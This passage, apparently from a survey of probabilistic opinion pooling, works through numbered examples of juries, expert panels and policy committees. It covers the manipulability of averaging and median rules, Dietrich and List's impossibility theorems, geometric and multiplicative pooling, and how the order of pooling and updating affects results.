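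With equal weights, the uncertain jurors' averages are 0.7 for p, 0.6 for q and 0.4 for both. The proposition p is not stable, because its probability would fall to exactly 1/2 if the jury learned that p and q were not both true. The most specific stable proposition is "p or q", with a probability of 0.9. The jury therefore accepts "p or q" and suspends judgment on contract, breach and liability. But if the contract were the only question, there would be just two possibilities, p would be stable, and the jury would accept it with the same probability of 0.7. Adding a question about breach would thus change the finding on the contract, and independence is supposed to prevent the agenda from influencing findings in this way.

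Dietrich and List nevertheless regard giving up independence as the most acceptable, or least unacceptable, way out. Propositions bear on one another, so a belief can reasonably depend on the probabilities of several propositions. They add that independence protects voting rules against strategic voting, which is presumably not a danger when a single person forms beliefs. This second point does not apply to a jury, because its members can misstate their opinions.

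### Acting without a verdict on the facts

The jury may not need yes/no beliefs. Suppose the loss is a if a defendant who is not liable has to pay, and b if the jury refuses a justified claim. If the probability of liability is x, ordering payment has an expected loss of a(1 − x) and refusing it has an expected loss of bx. The jury should therefore order payment if x is greater than a/(a + b). This threshold is 1/2 if the two errors are equally bad and 3/4 if a wrongful order is three times as bad as a wrongful refusal. With a pooled probability of 1/3, the defendant does not pay in either case.

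The same method can handle several decisions. Suppose one court order is appropriate if p is true, another if q is true, and payment of damages only if both are. If all errors are equally bad, the jury makes the first two orders and refuses the third. The court can carry out all three decisions, even though the findings "contract, breach, no liability" could not all be true. An action can be the best choice given the risk of error even if no one is certain of the facts behind it.

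But a court also has to give reasons, and later proceedings may rely on its findings. If the jury justifies each order with a yes or no about the facts, the contradiction returns. It can avoid this by giving the probabilities as its reasons. It can say that a contract and a breach are each likely, but that the probability of both is too low to justify damages.

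## An expert who exaggerates: manipulation of pooled probabilities

So far we have assumed that members report their opinions honestly, but a member may gain by misstating one. Suppose three experts estimate the probability that a glacier will collapse at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so the average is 0.5. If the third expert reports 1 instead of 0.8, the average rises to about 0.57, which is closer to her real view. The first expert can respond by reporting 0, which brings the average back to 0.5. The group's probabilities remain coherent, but they may no longer reflect what the experts think.

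### Opportunities to manipulate

Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, define manipulation without mentioning what the members want. A member can manipulate the group's probability for a proposition if

- an honest report would leave the group with a probability different from hers, and
- some dishonest report would move the group's probability in the direction of hers, while everyone else's report stays the same.

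A rule is *non-manipulable* if no member can ever do this for any proposition on the agenda. Their theorem, which the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science published online in 2025, concerns agendas that are algebras:

If an algebra contains more than one pair of a contingent proposition and its negation, every non-manipulable rule that adopts a probability assignment whenever all the members share it is a dictatorship.

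Dietrich and List call the condition about shared assignments consensus preservation. Their condition applies when everyone agrees on a whole assignment, whereas the one defined for the court applies when everyone is certain about the same proposition. The theorem holds with either condition, and even if the group only has to adopt shared assignments in which every probability is 0 or 1.

Any two of the three requirements are compatible. A dictatorship is non-manipulable and respects agreement. A rule that always returns the same probabilities is non-manipulable and has no dictator, but it does not respect agreement. Averaging respects agreement and has no dictator, but the third expert can manipulate it.

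The theorem is a counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s. With more than two candidates, virtually every non-dictatorial way of electing a winner sometimes gives voters an incentive to misstate their preferences. Applying that theorem directly, with every possible probability function as a candidate, would require specifying how each expert ranks all these functions, a requirement that Dietrich and List's definition avoids.

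### Why only dictatorships are left

The proof first derives independence. Suppose one expert changes her report but still gives p the same probability x, and the group's probability for p rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If x is above 0.4, an expert who believes the first report could manipulate the group by submitting the second. If x is 0.4 or less, an expert who believes the second report could manipulate the group by submitting the first. The same argument rules out a fall, and it works for any two numbers. We can then change the reports one expert at a time to show that the group's probability for p stays the same as long as every expert's probability for p does.

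If every expert gives p a probability of 0, independence lets us replace their reports with a single shared assignment that also gives p 0, without changing the group's probability for p. The group adopts the shared assignment, so it gives p 0 too. The classical theorem for algebras then implies that the pooling rule is linear, meaning that it takes a weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

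The last step uses *reinforcement monotonicity*, which means that the group's probability for a proposition does not change when a member who disagreed with that probability comes to accept it. Every non-manipulable rule satisfies this condition, because if the group's probability did change, the member could restore the old value, which she now accepts, by going back to her old report.

Averaging violates the condition. If the third expert honestly changes her mind from 0.8 to 0.5, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the group abandons the very number she has just accepted. She could then report 0.8 again and get exactly the result she believes in. In general, let a member with weight w report x while the others' weighted average is y. When she adopts the group's probability, the group's probability changes by

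w(1 − w)(y − x).

Unless x and y are equal, this is zero only if w is 0 or 1, so one member must have all the weight.

Dietrich and List proved the corresponding result for yes/no votes on path-connected agendas in 2007. In that setting, independence is enough to produce a dictator, by the Arrow-type theorem. With probabilities, independence still allows every weighted average, and reinforcement monotonicity is needed to exclude those without a dictator. Changing from votes to probabilities therefore avoids the counterpart of Arrow's theorem but not that of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's.

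### Medians and phantom voters

The theorem does not cover the case of a single proposition and its negation, where the median works if the number of experts is odd. In the glacier example the median is 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 if the third expert reports 1. She could change it only by reporting less than 0.5, which would move the median further from her own probability.

Hervé Moulin described all the rules of this kind in 1980. *Level-Strategyproof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) recounts his result. An anonymous rule that combines n numbers between 0 and 1, and adopts any number on which all experts agree, is non-manipulable exactly when it takes the median of the n reports and n − 1 fixed numbers, called *phantom voters*. With three experts there are two phantoms, and different choices of phantoms give quite different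 rules. The last column shows the results for reports of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, whose average is 0.4.

| Phantoms | Resulting rule | Group's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | lowest report | 0.10 |
| 0 and 1 | ordinary median | 0.20 |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | median with evenly spaced phantoms | 0.33 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | median of 1/2, the lowest and the highest report | 0.50 |

When several propositions are connected, it is difficult to choose phantoms that keep the results coherent. Ordinary medians fail on the court's agenda, as the example of the three uncertain judges showed, but two of the other rules succeed on its original three propositions, p, q and "p and q". One takes the lowest probability that any judge gives to each proposition. Duddy and Piggins constructed the other, shown in the last row, to avoid vetoes. This rule is anonymous, systematic and consensus-preserving, and no judge can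 manipulate it.

The court's agenda is not an algebra, so Dietrich and List's theorem does not exclude these rules. Adding "p or q" brings the impossibility back, since only weighted averages then satisfy independence and consensus preservation. The last rule fails, for example, if all the judges are certain that p and q are not both true, one judge gives each of them 0.3, and the others give each 0.2. The rule returns 0.3 for p and 0.3 for q, so coherence requires 0.6 for "p or q". But the first judge gives "p or q" 0.6 and the others give it 0.4, so the rule returns 0.5.

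### Three theorems for judgments of any kind

In their 2026 paper on collective intelligence, Dietrich and List extend the analysis to any variables whose values can be ordered, including economic quantities and probabilities. They add a condition called *pairwise neutrality*, which requires that when a group is split between two complete sets of judgments, the winner depends on who supports each set, not on its content. If coalition C's set wins, and the two camps then exchange judgments, C's new set must win.

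An aggregation problem is *non-simple* if some assignment of values to three or more variables is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any one of the values is removed. This generalises the earlier term for agendas. The three theorems are:

1. For a non-simple problem, no rule satisfies universal domain, anonymity, pairwise neutrality, independence and reinforcement monotonicity and always returns consistent judgments.
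2. Every non-manipulable rule with a universal domain satisfies independence and reinforcement monotonicity.
3. For a non-simple problem, therefore, no non-manipulable rule satisfies universal domain, anonymity and pairwise neutrality and always returns consistent judgments.

Theorem 2 gives conditions that are necessary but not sufficient. For an exact characterisation, Dietrich and List keep independence and add two requirements. First, the group's value must not change when a member's value moves closer to it. Second, when a member who agreed with the group changes her value, the group's value must not move further in that direction than hers does.

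Probability assignments on the court's agenda form a non-simple problem, because probabilities of 0.8 for p, 0.7 for q and 0.4 for "p and q" are incoherent, although any two of them are coherent together. Theorem 3 therefore applies even without "p or q", and the two rules that worked for the court must each violate at least one of the theorem's conditions.

Both rules violate pairwise neutrality. Suppose one judge submits the row (0.6, 0.6, 0.5) and the other two submit (0.9, 0.9, 0.85). Both rules return the lower row. If the first judge swaps rows with the other two, both rules still return the lower row, although pairwise neutrality requires them to return the higher one.

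Moulin's result shows why no other choice of phantoms helps three judges, provided the court adopts any row they all share. Suppose they all give q and "p and q" a probability of 0, so they can disagree only about p. If both phantoms for p were above 0, we could choose two probabilities a < b that are no higher than either phantom. If the judges then split between a and b, the court would return b whether one or two of them supported it, which violates pairwise neutrality. So one phantom must be 0, and the same reasoning at the other end of the scale shows that the other must be 1. Similar arguments apply to q and "p and q". This leaves only ordinary medians, which can be incoherent.

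Dietrich and List consider pairwise neutrality hard to give up, but for probabilities it is less obviously compelling than anonymity. A court might reasonably favour the lower of two probabilities of liability, much as it places the burden of proof on the claimant. But a panel that wants only the best estimate has no reason to favour low numbers or numbers near 1/2.

When the judgments are probabilities, averaging satisfies every condition in Theorem 1 except reinforcement monotonicity. Dietrich and List themselves ask why failing this condition should rule averaging out, since it seems plausible in its own right. The main argument for the condition is its connection with manipulation, so a group whose members are honest has little reason to insist on it.

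### Protecting some propositions but not others

A group can also decide which of its probabilities matter most and protect only those from manipulation. Dietrich and List (2023) consider a rule that takes the median for each of several logically independent premises and treats the premises as probabilistically independent. For the court's uncertain judges, the medians are 0.8 for p and 0.7 for q, so this rule gives "p and q" a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

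No judge can manipulate the probability of either premise, but judge 3 can manipulate the conclusion. She gives q a probability of 0.8 and "p and q" a probability of 0.35. If she reports about 0.44 for q, the median for q falls to 0.44 and the result for "p and q" becomes 0.35, matching her own figure. This moves the court's probability for breach away from her view, but a judge who cares mainly about liability may well accept that.

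Laraki and Varloot apply non-manipulability to a different group of propositions. They study outcomes with a natural order, such as the size of an eruption, and require that no expert can manipulate the probability that the outcome is at or below any given threshold. This condition, which they call *level-strategyproofness*, amounts to non-manipulability on a nested agenda, like the one about an ice-free Arctic by 2040 or by 2060. At each threshold, the anonymous rules that satisfy it take the median of the experts' probabilities and a set of phantoms, which may rise with the threshold.

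The phantoms must be constant if the group is also to accept every event that all the experts are certain of. Two notable choices are the *middlemost cumulative*, which is the ordinary median for an odd number of experts, and the *proportional cumulative*, which spaces the phantoms evenly, at 1/3 and 2/3 for three experts.

| | By 2040 | By 2060 | Between the two dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
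| Expert 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Expert 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Middlemost cumulative | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Proportional cumulative | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The last column is the difference between the first two, so the results are coherent, but an expert can manipulate that column. If expert 3 reports 0.2 for 2040 and leaves 0.9 for 2060, the middlemost cumulative gives the interval a probability of 0.4, which is what she actually believes. But this also lowers the group's probability for 2040, which she already thinks is too low. Laraki and Varloot prove that a level-strategyproof rule that also satisfies independence for every event, including such intervals, must be a dictatorship.

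The choice between the two rules is a trade-off. If two experts are certain of one outcome and a third is certain of another, the middlemost cumulative ignores the third expert, while the proportional cumulative gives the outcomes probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. But the proportional cumulative can give zero probability to an interval that every expert considers possible. With two experts, its only phantom is 1/2, so the group's cumulative probability at each threshold is the median of 1/2 and the experts' two values. If the experts give cumulative probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7 at one threshold and 0.3 and 0.8 at a higher one, the group value is 0.5 at both. The interval between the thresholds then gets zero probability, although each expert gives it 0.1.

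### What happens if everyone exaggerates

Non-manipulability concerns what members could do, given the others' reports. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, argue that predicting what members will do requires a model of the decision that follows. In their model, a group averages its members' reported probabilities and uses the result to invest its common wealth. The members have the same goals and attitude to risk, know one another's beliefs, and disagree only about the probabilities of the possible states of the world.

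The simplest case has two states, equally priced investments and logarithmic utility. The group then invests in each state in proportion to its pooled probability, so each member wants the pooled probability to equal her own. The outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no member can do better by changing her report alone.

If the members really believe 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, they report 0, 0 and 1. The first two would like to lower the average and the third would like to raise it, but their reports are already at the limits. The members are in effect voting yes or no, and the average is 1/3 instead of the 0.4 that honest reports would give. For the glacier experts, the equilibrium reports are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the average is the same as if everyone had been honest.

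Chambers and colleagues prove that with two states, the equilibrium average is the median of the members' true beliefs and the evenly spaced phantoms 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. The proportional cumulative has the same formula at a single threshold. So when strategic members know that the group will average their reports, the average equals the result this median rule would give if they reported honestly.

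With three states, exaggeration can hurt everyone. Suppose one member assigns the states probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0) and another assigns (0, 1/2, 1/2). If both report honestly, the average is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). In equilibrium, they report (2/3, 1/3, 0) and (0, 1/3, 2/3), and the average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Both members prefer the honest result, but each has a reason to overstate the probability of the state that only she considers possible.

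Chambers and colleagues also ask which results a group could reach as the equilibrium of some procedure. Any such result must stay the same when any members' beliefs move part or all of the way towards it. This *recursive invariance* resembles reinforcement monotonicity but applies to whole probability assignments. The *geometric median* is one rule that satisfies it for an odd number of members. This rule picks the assignment with the smallest total distance from the members' assignments. The result is always coherent, and with three or more members some procedure produces it in equilibrium. But Chambers and colleagues leave open whether, with more than two states, any attractive rule makes honesty each member's best choice whatever the others report.

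### Logarithmic pools are easier to manipulate

Another way to combine probabilities is the *logarithmic pool*. For each outcome, it raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results together, and then rescales the products to add up to 1. With two outcomes, it averages the log odds.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives the glacier experts a group probability of 0.5, just as ordinary averaging does. But it lets the third expert shift the result further by exaggerating. Her honest odds are 4 to 1, and the others' are 1 to 4 and 1 to 1. If she reports odds of 256 to 1, a probability of about 0.996, the product of the three odds is 64. Its cube root is 4, so the group's probability becomes 0.8, the same as her honest probability. With ordinary averaging, she could not raise it above 0.57.

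*Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (Feys 2026) studies the formulas that set prices on blockchain exchanges and, as a by-product, proves a general result about pooling. A pool is *externally Bayesian* if the result is the same whether the members update on shared evidence before or after pooling. With three or more outcomes, an externally Bayesian pool that is anonymous, continuous, responsive to the members and respectful of unanimous opinions cannot prevent members from bringing the result closer to their own beliefs by misreporting. Feys measures closeness by comparing the logarithms of the ratios between probabilities.

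The other conditions require the pool to be logarithmic, which makes it a weighted average of log ratios. Unlike probabilities, log ratios have no upper or lower limit, so any member with a weight strictly between 0 and 1 can exaggerate enough to move the result to her own opinion. If two such members disagree, each can always undo the other's exaggeration, so no pair of reports satisfies both. With two outcomes, the logarithmic pool is no harder to manipulate, but medians of the log odds can be used instead and meet Feys's conditions for fair aggregation.

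### How serious is the problem?

All these results assume that members want to pull the group towards their own opinions. Dietrich and List's condition is especially demanding because it counts as manipulation any movement in a member's direction on any proposition, even if the group moves away from her on others or overshoots her opinion. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) makes a similar point about their earlier condition for votes, which must hold for every preference that favours results closer to a voter's own judgments. Under a weaker condition, where voters care only about how many pairwise comparisons the group ranks differently from them, Kemeny's rule, which minimises the total number of disagreements with the voters, can prevent manipulation with up to three options, but not with four or more.

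Members may also not want to pull the group towards their first opinion. An expert who regards her colleagues' probabilities as evidence may think that an honest average is more accurate than her own estimate. Dietrich and List mention that some people value stating their true opinion for its own sake, and that misreporting can damage a person's reputation if colleagues have heard them say something different in discussion. These motives are plausible for a panel of scientists with no stake in the result, but harder to rely on for advisers with a financial interest in a drug's approval, a conflict that Laraki and Varloot mention in connection with the US Food and Drug Administration.

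An expert needs to know very little about the others' opinions, or how to exploit them, to manipulate an average, so the need for such knowledge offers little protection. In a group of three, an expert who believes 0.8 gets a result nearer her own view by reporting 1 than by being honest whenever the other two average less than 0.75. However, a member with weight w can't move the average by more than w, which is 0.05 in a panel of twenty with equal weights.

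If the truth eventually comes out, the group can pay its experts for accuracy. *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) notes that proper scoring rules then make honest forecasts easy to obtain. Under the Brier score, an expert who believes 0.8 expects a penalty of 0.16 if she reports 0.8 and 0.20 if she reports 1. But if she also cares about the group's figure, she will still find slight exaggeration worthwhile, because reporting 0.81 raises her expected penalty by just 0.0001 and raises a three-person average by about 0.0033. Larger payments reduce the exaggeration but do not eliminate it.

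Other rewards can make matters worse. The survey *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen in which the expert with the closest forecast wins a prize. When there are very many experts, each puts more weight on their private information than an honest forecast would, because a prize is worth more when fewer people share it. Giving accurate experts more weight in future averages is also risky. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017) reports Bayarri and DeGroot's finding that experts who want to maximise their later weight report honestly only if the value they attach to that weight is logarithmic.

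Experts also can't be paid for accuracy if nobody ever learns the answer, or if the answer comes too late. Laraki and Varloot developed their rules for such cases, including distant or catastrophic events. Baillon, Tereick and Wang (2025), in *Follow the money, not the majority*, propose a market mechanism that rewards accuracy about events that never resolve. A court has the same problem, because no later event will show whether there was a contract. It has to rely on its judges' honesty or accept a rule such as the median of 1/2 and the lowest and highest opinions. That rule prevents manipulation on the court's three propositions by ignoring much of what the judges report.

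## A policy committee that receives evidence: updating and independent events

A committee may pool its members' probabilities in January and learn something relevant in March. It can then update the pooled probabilities, or the members can update their own and pool again. With linear pooling, these two procedures can give different results.

Suppose two members with equal weights consider whether parliament will pass a reform (E) and whether the reform will raise tax revenue (A). The reform can raise revenue only if it passes.

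| | E | A, if E holds | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Member 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.50 | | 0.37 |

Parliament passes the reform. If the members update before pooling, they give A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their average is 0.5. If the committee pools before updating, it starts with 0.5 for E and 0.37 for A, so its new probability for A is 0.37/0.5 = 0.74.

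The reason is that pooling first changes the members' weights. Write eᵢ for member i's probability for E, and aᵢ for that member's probability for A if E holds. The pooled probability for A, once the committee learns E, is

(w₁e₁a₁ + w₂e₂a₂) / (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂).

The committee multiplies each member's weight by the probability that the member gave to E, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Member 1, who expected the reform to pass, now has a weight of 0.8, and member 2 has 0.2. The new average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

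If the original weights are w and 1 − w, the two procedures differ by

w(1 − w)(e₁ − e₂)(a₁ − a₂) / (we₁ + (1 − w)e₂).

For two members, averaging before updating on E gives the same probability of A as averaging afterwards if they agree on the probability of E or on the probability of A given E. If they disagree on both, the results match only if one member has all the weight. In a larger group where one member disagrees with all the others on both and the others agree among themselves, the results match only if that member has all the weight or none. Only a dictatorial average therefore gives the same result in either order for every combination of opinions.

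On an algebra with at least three possibilities, independence and consensus preservation leave only weighted averages. If the order of pooling and updating also must not matter, only dictatorships remain, so an impossibility returns even though the group answers with probabilities.

### Should a good prediction earn more weight?

The reweighting is correct if the weights express how likely each member is to be right about the situation. Parliament's decision is then evidence in favour of member 1, and Bayes' theorem requires the shift from 0.5 to 0.8. The committee could get 0.74 in either order by revising the weights whenever evidence arrives. But it would have to record how probable each member had found every piece of evidence, and the weights would no longer be fixed.

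If the weights are equal because every member deserves an equal say, the shift is hard to justify. Guessing a vote in parliament correctly is not a good reason to give a member four times as much say about tax revenue.

Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the order also creates an opportunity for manipulation. An official who wants the committee to expect higher revenue can hold back the news about parliament until the members have pooled their opinions. The official needn't lie, and may even think the later figure is better.

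### Geometric pooling

Externally Bayesian pools avoid this problem because they give the same result whether members pool before or after updating on shared evidence. Madansky proposed this condition in 1964, and it also covers evidence that only makes an event more or less likely. Suppose a leaked count of votes is four times as likely to appear if the reform will pass as if it will fail. Averaging first gives E a probability of 0.5, which the leak raises to 0.8. If the members update first, their probabilities rise to about 0.94 and 0.5, and the average is only 0.72.

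*Geometric pooling*, also called the logarithmic pool, which was so easy to manipulate, satisfies the condition. With two equally weighted members, it multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

| Possibility | Member 1 | Member 2 | Square root of the product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reform passes and raises revenue | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.1875 |
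| The reform passes but does not raise revenue | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.1875 |
| The reform fails | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.6250 |

When parliament passes the reform, the last row is ruled out and the other two are equally probable, so A has a probability of 0.5. If the members update first, their probabilities for A are 0.9 and 0.1, and the geometric pool of these is also 0.5.

Geometric pooling gives the same result whether the members update before or after pooling. Apart from rescaling, updating on evidence multiplies each member's probability for a possibility by L, the likelihood of the evidence in that possibility. If the members update first, geometric pooling raises L to the power of each member's weight and multiplies the results. The weights add up to 1, so the product is L. Updating after pooling also multiplies the pooled probabilities by L.

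Dietrich and List credit Christian Genest with showing in 1984 that geometric pools are externally Bayesian and adopt any assignment that all members share. Some other rules also have both properties. For example, the weights may vary with the members' opinions, as long as they stay the same when shared evidence changes those opinions. Genest, McConway and Schervish described all externally Bayesian rules in 1986. Further conditions rule out all of them except geometric pooling, but Dietrich and List regard these conditions as technical and not compelling in themselves.

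### What geometric pooling gives up

Geometric pooling violates independence. In the table, the committee gives E a probability of 0.375. If it had asked only whether the reform would pass, the square roots would both have been 0.4 and the probability of E would have been 0.5, even though the members' probabilities for E are 0.8 and 0.2 in both cases. Also asking about tax revenue lowers the group's probability that the reform passes, because the members disagree about revenue and geometric means are small where people disagree.

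McConway proved in 1981 that a pooling method satisfies independence exactly when adding or removing questions never changes its answers to the others. No one can manipulate a committee that uses geometric pooling by choosing when to present evidence, but whoever writes its agenda can influence the result.

Geometric pooling also has a smaller domain. Dietrich and List define it only for members who give every possibility a positive probability, since a zero from one member excludes that possibility for the whole group. In the court's paradox, with which the theory of judgment aggregation began, the three judges were certain of three different possibilities. Geometric pooling gives no answer there, because all the products are zero and there is nothing to rescale.

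### When members have different evidence

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that everyone receives. Dietrich and List argue that it loses its appeal when the members' opinions come from separate private evidence. They argue the same about the requirement that the committee adopt any probability assignment its members all share.

Suppose two experts start from a probability of 0.5, and each moves to 0.9 after receiving independent evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 9, so together they raise the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.988. Linear and geometric pooling both return 0.9, which reflects only one expert's evidence.

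For such cases Dietrich and List recommend *multiplicative pooling*, which multiplies the members' probabilities for each possibility without taking a root, multiplies the result by a fixed probability function, and then rescales. The fixed function corrects for background information that all the members share. If two experts start from the same prior probability, for example, multiplying their opinions counts the prior twice, so the rule has to divide it out once.

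*Individualwise Bayesianity* requires a pooling rule to give the same result whether one member learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Only multiplicative rules satisfy this condition, at least when every member gives every possibility a positive probability. Geometric pooling fails it because a member's private evidence counts only in proportion to that member's weight.

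Linear pooling has no comparable justification in terms of evidence. Dietrich and List conclude that one can defend it as a fair procedure but not as a way of using what the members know. Giving more weight to better-informed members does not change this, since if two experts both report 0.9, any weighted average of their probabilities is still 0.9 rather than 0.988.

### A committee that agrees about what it will learn

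Gordienko and colleagues keep linear pooling and restrict the evidence instead. Their example is a committee of three that considers population ageing, immigration and tax revenue:

- a: Population ageing is straining the healthcare and pension systems.
- b: New immigration policies are needed to attract skilled professionals.
- c: Current tax revenue is enough to meet the costs of ageing.

The second member is the person whose published probabilities were incoherent. The table uses corrected values, with the probability of all three together raised from 0.15 to 0.25, the same as for "b and c".

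| | a | b | c | a and b | a and c | b and c | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Member 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Member 3 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The members disagree about immigration policy but agree on the probabilities of a, c and "a and c". Gordienko and colleagues call such a set of propositions the *common ground*. It must contain the conjunction of any two of its propositions, and no member may give any proposition in it a probability of 0. They prove that if the group learns only propositions from the common ground, linear pooling and Bayesian updating give the same result in either order.

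This follows from the formula for the weights. If every member gave the learned proposition the same probability, multiplying the weights by that probability and rescaling leaves them unchanged.

The committee first learns a and then learns that c is false. Its probabilities for b change as follows.

| | At the start | After learning a | After also learning "not c" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.80 | 0.857 | 0.875 |
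| Member 2 | 0.50 | 0.714 | 0.625 |
| Member 3 | 0.40 | 0.429 | 0.500 |
| Average of the updated opinions | 0.567 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Update of the average opinion | 0.567 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The incoherent figure gives the second member a final probability of 0.875 and the committee a final probability of 0.75. Correcting it changes the committee's final probability but does not affect the theorem.

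The second step works because the members also agreed on the probability of "a and c". After learning a, they all give c the same new probability, 0.30/0.70. If they had agreed on a and c separately but not on the conjunction, learning a would have made them disagree about c, and the order of averaging and updating could have mattered at the next step.

Gordienko and colleagues call learning from the common ground *fair*, because new information then benefits all members equally. But the restriction is severe, because committees often seek evidence on the questions that divide them, which are outside the common ground. If this committee learns b, the probability of a is 0.833 if members update before pooling and 0.824 if they pool before updating. The difference is small here because the members' probabilities for b are only weakly related to their conditional probabilities for a given b.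 In the two-member committee, the difference was 0.24.

### Updating yes/no judgments

In *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation* (2024), Dietrich and List ask the same question about votes. Bayes' theorem cannot be used to revise a set of yeses and noes, so they allow many methods of revision and impose three requirements. A voter must accept what she learns, change nothing if she already accepted it, and never move from a complete and consistent set to an incomplete or inconsistent one.

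One such method changes as few answers as possible. The example below uses the propositions A, "if A then B" and B, connected as they were for the climate panel, so only (1,1,0) is inconsistent.

| | Before learning A | After learning A |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | (0,0,1) | (1,0,1) |
| Expert 2 | (0,1,0) | (1,1,1) |
| Expert 3 | (0,0,0) | (1,0,0) |
| Majority | (0,0,0) | (1,0,1) |

Expert 2 can't just change her answer on A, because (1,1,0) is inconsistent. She also has to change her answer on either the conditional or B, and in such ties the method changes the answer on B. The majority then accepts B. If the experts instead vote first and the panel revises the majority's row, (0,0,0) becomes (1,0,0), and the panel rejects B.

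Neither majority voting nor this method of revision is to blame. Dietrich and List prove that on any non-simple agenda, every aggregation rule fails to give the same result in both orders, whatever revision method of this kind everyone uses, if the rule satisfies universal domain, systematicity and three mild conditions:

- The result is not always the same.
- Extra support for an accepted proposition never leads to its rejection.
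- There is no fixed set of members such that the group accepts exactly what all of them accept.

The theorem does not require the group's judgments to be consistent or complete. Even a group that tolerates contradictions can't satisfy its conditions.

Gordienko and colleagues say that this impossibility arises when members start with different degrees of confidence. The table counts against that explanation, since all three experts reject A at the start and the order still matters. In terms of probabilities, they all give A a probability of 0. The common ground excludes this, and Bayesian updating on A is then undefined. The votes don't record how the rest of an expert's opinions would change if A turned out to be true. Conditional probabilities record this for every proposition that a member considers possible.

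Several escapes exist, but Dietrich and List describe most of them as contrived. On the agenda of p, q and "p if and only if q", the odd-number rule works with a suitable revision method. For the climate agenda, a relative of the court's unanimity rule works too. It accepts each of A, "if A then B" and "not B" only if everyone does. But the matching revision method has the strange consequence that anyone who newly learns that CO2 is above the threshold must conclude, whatever they thought before, that the mechanism does not exist and the ice has nevertheless gone.

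Dietrich and List take seriously the escape of giving up systematicity. The group votes only on premises, such as A and "if A then B", and deduces the rest, and each person revises opinions in the same way. In the example, the panel rejects the conditional both before and after learning A, so it reaches no conclusion about B in either order. However, a panel that learns a conclusion such as B directly may fail to accept it, because it deduces all its opinions from the premises.

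### Events that every member considers unrelated

Linear pooling can also create a connection between events that no member believes in. Two events are *probabilistically independent* if the probability of both is the product of their probabilities, so that learning one does not change the probability of the other. (This has nothing to do with independence as a condition on aggregation rules.)

Let A now be the proposition that the birth rate will rise and B the proposition that oil prices will fall. One member is optimistic about both and the other is pessimistic about both.

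| | A | B | A and B | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Pessimist | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Both members think the birth rate is independent of oil prices. But if the committee learns that the birth rate has risen, its probability for cheaper oil goes from 0.50 to 0.34/0.50 = 0.68. The members' weights have again changed to 0.8 and 0.2. The committee treats the rise as a sign that the optimist is right, and the optimist also expects cheaper oil.

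The extra 0.09 for "A and B" is the covariance of the members' opinions, which also produced the gap in the GDP forecasts. The covariance is zero if the members agree on the probability of A or of B, and negative if the member who finds A more probable finds B less probable.

According to Dietrich and List, Carl Wagner showed in 1984 that no rule satisfying the independence condition preserves probabilistic independence, except degenerate ones such as dictatorships. In 1987, Genest and Wagner extended the result to a much wider class of rules, including every non-dictatorial linear, geometric or multiplicative pool.

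Geometric pooling preserves independence in the table above, where it gives each of the four combinations of A and B a probability of 0.25. But it can fail to preserve independence when the committee makes finer distinctions. Suppose both members still give each combination 0.25, but they disagree about which event will come first if both occur. One member divides the 0.25 for "A and B" into 0.20 and 0.05, and the other into 0.05 and 0.20. The geometric mean for each order is 0.10, while the other three combinations keep 0.25. After rescaling, A and B each have a probability of about 0.47. If they were independent, "A and B" would have a probability of about 0.22, but it has about 0.21, so the disagreement about their order has made them dependent.

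### Does it matter if the group loses an independence?

Some events are independent only by coincidence. On a fair die, rolling an even number and rolling at most four are independent, because the probability of both is 1/3, which equals 1/2 × 2/3. The same roll determines both events, so their independence doesn't come from separate causes, and a small bias in the die can destroy it. Dietrich and List therefore question whether a group must preserve every independence its members share. They find it more plausible to preserve only those that come from the causal structure, a proposal they developed with Richard Bradley.

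This reply makes Genest and Wagner's theorem a weaker objection to any particular rule. Averaging still has a problem with births and oil prices, because the members do believe that the causes are separate. One could still defend 0.34 as a report of the committee's uncertainty about which member to trust. But a treasury that reads it as a forecast would prepare for a connection between births and oil prices that neither member expects.

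Averaging is the only non-dictatorial rule that satisfies both independence and consensus preservation on a rich agenda. These difficulties with averaging therefore add to the case against requiring independence for compounds such as "A and B".

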